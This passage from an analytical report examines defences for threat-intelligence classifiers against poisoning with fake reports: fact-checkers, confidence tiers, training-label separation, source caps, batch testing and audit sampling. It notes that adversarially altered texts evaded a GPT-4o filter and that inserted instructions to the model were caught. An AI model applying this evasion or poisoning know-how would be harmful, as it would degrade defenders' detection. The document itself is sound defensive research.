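False rejections add up because most reports are genuine. Suppose 10 of 1,000 incoming reports are fully generated fakes and a team checks all 1,000 with VeraCTI. At the published rates, it would flag nine or ten of the fakes and about 119 genuine reports, so more than nine in ten flagged reports would be genuine. Shafee and colleagues propose using a fact-checker early in the pipeline to filter out unverifiable content and save analysts work. This filter would also discard the early warnings that make social media useful to analysts.

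### Filters against attackers who adapt

Reported detection rates usually come from tests on fakes that were not designed to evade the detector. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tested a simple filter based on GPT-4o on texts that software had subtly altered to mislead classifiers of spam, hate speech and toxic comments. The filter missed 92% to 100% of these texts and wrongly flagged up to 32% of ordinary ones. It did catch every example of a cruder attack that inserted instructions for the model into the text.

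That filter judged texts without outside evidence, so its failure doesn't show that VeraCTI or LRCTI would fail as badly. Rewording a false claim does not create a genuine record that supports it. But a claim checker can also fail, because it depends on a language model to pick out the right claim. Mezzi and colleagues explain that genuine reports often mention other hacker groups and earlier attacks for context, and that language models confuse these with the subject of the report. A checker could therefore verify a true background detail and miss the false claim.

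There is little evidence on how well complete systems handle fake texts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers had tested AI agents only under benign conditions. It recommends using language models to help with collection and sorting while analysts remain responsible for verification.

### Three levels of confidence instead of a yes or no

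A team can avoid some false rejections by keeping unconfirmed reports without acting on them automatically. Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues (2026), in *From Sandbox to Enforcement*, do this for data from a sandbox, an isolated computer on which analysts run malware to see what it does. Their system gives each item one of three levels:

| Level | Evidence | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | At least one source besides the sandbox | May block it automatically |
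| Attested | The sandbox alone, but it recorded lasting or directly witnessed behaviour | Sends it to an analyst |
| Observed | The sandbox alone, and only a detail that attackers change easily, such as an internet address | Keeps it as context |

In a test with 35 malware samples, 48 of 489 items (9.8%) qualified for automatic action. For 34 of the 48, the second source was MalwareBazaar, the public collection the researchers had taken the samples from, so these items were not a strong test of corroboration. The other 14 (3% of all items) had support that did not follow from how the researchers chose the samples.

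Kekatos and colleagues warn that a single poisoned entry in an open feed could promote a harmless item to the top level. Confirmation by another sensor is safer, because an outsider can't simply post to it. News outlets have repeated false breach claims, so two feeds that copied the same story should count as one source.

The system is designed to control automatic blocking, but the researchers did not connect it to real blocking tools or use it to select training data. Its three levels would still suit a retraining loop, because a team could respond to an unconfirmed warning immediately and wait for confirmation before training on it.

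### Approving an alert without choosing its training label

In the pipeline that Shafee and colleagues describe, an analyst who approves an alert also labels it as a positive training example. The poisoning attack depends on this link, and separating the two decisions would remove it. The analyst would still decide quickly whether an alert deserves attention, and someone would decide later whether the classifier should learn from it.

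| What the analyst finds | Immediate response | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed threat | Act on it | Positive example |
| A security claim that nobody can confirm yet | Investigate, with cheap precautions | Hold back |
| A false report | Reject it and record the source | Leave out |
| No security content | Reject it | Negative example, after testing |

Unconfirmed warnings and false reports are left out of the negative examples because both are about security. Labelling them negative would train the classifier to reject genuine warnings.

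Training a classifier on imitation texts correctly labelled "negative" might teach it to recognise others, but only if it can tell them apart from genuine warnings. In the earlier one-input example, threat-like texts labelled negative made the classifier miss many more threats. The same would happen if the labels were correct, so a team should test the effect before relying on such examples.

Some teams already require more than relevance. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's threat-intelligence analysts accept an article only if it gives usable information about a threat and its target. The notice about sorting drafts by colour would fail that test. Language models are not yet a safe substitute for the analysts. The four models tested in the paper accepted most of the articles they should have, but also many that the analysts would have rejected.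 The newest was o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, so current models may do better.

The main drawback of training only on confirmed threats is the time it takes to confirm them. Analysts at Microsoft typically need several hours to analyse one incident. The training data would also be older and skewed towards well-documented products, so the classifier could get worse at recognising unfamiliar threats even if nobody attacked it.

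### Limiting what one source can add

A team that can't verify every text can limit how many unverified texts each account adds to the training set. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 1,881 accounts to add all 9,402 imitation texts from the published experiment. But the limit would also exclude most of the output of honest accounts that post often. The SYNAPSE monitor, for instance, collected more than 195,000 tweets from 80 accounts. Exempting trusted accounts would solve that problem, but an attacker who took over one of them could then add fakes without limit.

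Limiting the total from all unverified sources is stronger, because an attacker can't get around it by opening more accounts. If the limit were 5% of the positive examples, a training set with 11,074 verified warnings would have room for 583 unverified ones. In the experiment by Shafee and colleagues, the first 500 fakes lowered F1 by only about one point.

An overall limit does not protect small topics, because all 583 texts could concern a product that appears in only 20 genuine warnings. A separate 5% limit for each product would admit just one unverified text about it. The research on hidden triggers suggests that even one could matter if the classifier has very few examples to learn from.

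Removing near-copies helps enforce these limits by stopping anyone from filling the quota with slight variations of one text. The team loses little if it deletes the copies from the training data but keeps them on the dashboard, where a second report of the same flaw may contain a new detail. Removing near-copies is a weak defence against varied fakes, because the filters can miss paraphrases.

### Testing a batch before the classifier keeps it

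A team can also train a trial version of the classifier on each new batch of texts and compare it with the old version on a trusted set. If the trial version does worse, the team rejects the batch. This catches harmful texts without anyone having to recognise them as fake.

Nelson and colleagues tested such a defence on the SpamBayes filter in the 2008 paper in which they attacked it. They measured how adding each message to a small training set changed the filter's results, and rejected messages that did too much damage. This caught all the messages that attacked legitimate mail in general, without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against messages meant to block one particular future email, because the test mail included nothing like that email. A team that reads threat reports would face the same problem if its test set had no warnings about the product an attacker cared about.

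An attacker can spread damage over many small steps, and comparing each version of the classifier only with the previous one will miss the total. The seven-round experiment by Shafee and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose a team rejects any batch that lowers F1 by more than 0.02. If it compares each version with the one before, it accepts the batches in rounds 2 and 3, which lower F1 by 0.015 each, and first rejects a batch in round 4, when 4,500 fakes are already in the training data. If it compares each version with the clean classifier, whose F1 was 0.947, it accepts round 1 but rejects round 2, so only 500 fakes get in. The published figures have the problems described earlier, but the principle does not depend on them.

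Small steps are also hard to detect with a small test set. With 1,000 genuine warnings, a recall of 93% has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a batch that lowers recall by one point could easily pass. Testing both versions of the classifier on the same texts makes the comparison more precise. Retraining also causes random variation, which a team can measure by training several times on the same data.

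The test texts must come from a source an attacker could not have reached, such as verified reports from before the team began collecting strangers' posts. They also go out of date, so the team has to add recent warnings, and checking those takes as much work as checking new training data.

If a bad batch gets through anyway, the team can go back to an earlier version of the classifier. This is quick, but it works fully only if the team knows when the first fake arrived and kept a version from before then. Retraining without the fakes the team has found may not be enough, because the model can learn the same thing from those the team missed, as it did in Schoepf and Foster's study. Going back to an earlier version also discards what the classifier has since learned from genuine texts, so the team needs to keep each version's training data along with the model.

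### How many texts does an audit need to check?

Checking a random sample is a cheaper way to find out whether a batch contains many fakes. If a share f of a large batch is fake and an auditor checks n random texts against outside evidence, the probability of finding at least one fake is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f = 0.10 of a batch is fake, a random sample of n = 29 texts has a 95.3% chance (1 − 0.9²⁹) of containing at least one fake. This chance depends heavily on the share of fakes but hardly at all on the size of the batch.

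| Share of fakes in the batch | Texts to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If an audit of 29 texts finds no fakes, the batch may still contain some, but a share above 10% is unlikely. This is useful to know because small shares of fakes did little damage in the published experiment. If the audit finds one fake, the true share could be anywhere from 0.1% to about 18%, so the team would need to check more texts before deciding what to do with the batch.

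The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fake. If the auditor recognises only a share s of them, the probability of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − f × s)ⁿ. Shafee and colleagues' reviewers judged only whether texts resembled security writing, and they rejected 12% of the imitations. At that rate, an audit of 29 texts would have a 30% chance of finding a fake. The real chance would probably be lower, because an analyst who saw the same style has already accepted the texts in a training batch.

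False alarms make a style-based audit even less useful. The professionals in the 2021 experiment by Ranade and colleagues rejected 21% of the fakes and 26% of the genuine texts. If they audited 29 texts, they would reject about 7.5 on average from a batch with 10% fakes and about 7.7 from a clean batch. They could not tell the two batches apart, even with a larger sample.

Automated checkers have a milder form of this problem. VeraCTI wrongly rejected 12% of genuine reports, so it would flag at least one text in about 98% of clean samples of 29. A person would have to investigate each flag, and "not yet confirmed" would have to be a separate result from "false".

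At three hours per text, checking 29 texts properly takes 87 hours, or more than two working weeks for one person. That is too much for a small team that retrains every week, but may be manageable for one that retrains every few months. Short notices about known products should take less time than the incidents Microsoft's analysts study.

Choosing where to sample can reduce the work. Suppose 10% of a batch is fake and all the fakes come from new accounts, which supplied 20% of the texts. Half of the texts from new accounts are then fake, so checking five texts from those accounts gives a 97% chance of finding at least one fake. The team should still sample some texts from established accounts, because an attacker may have taken one over.
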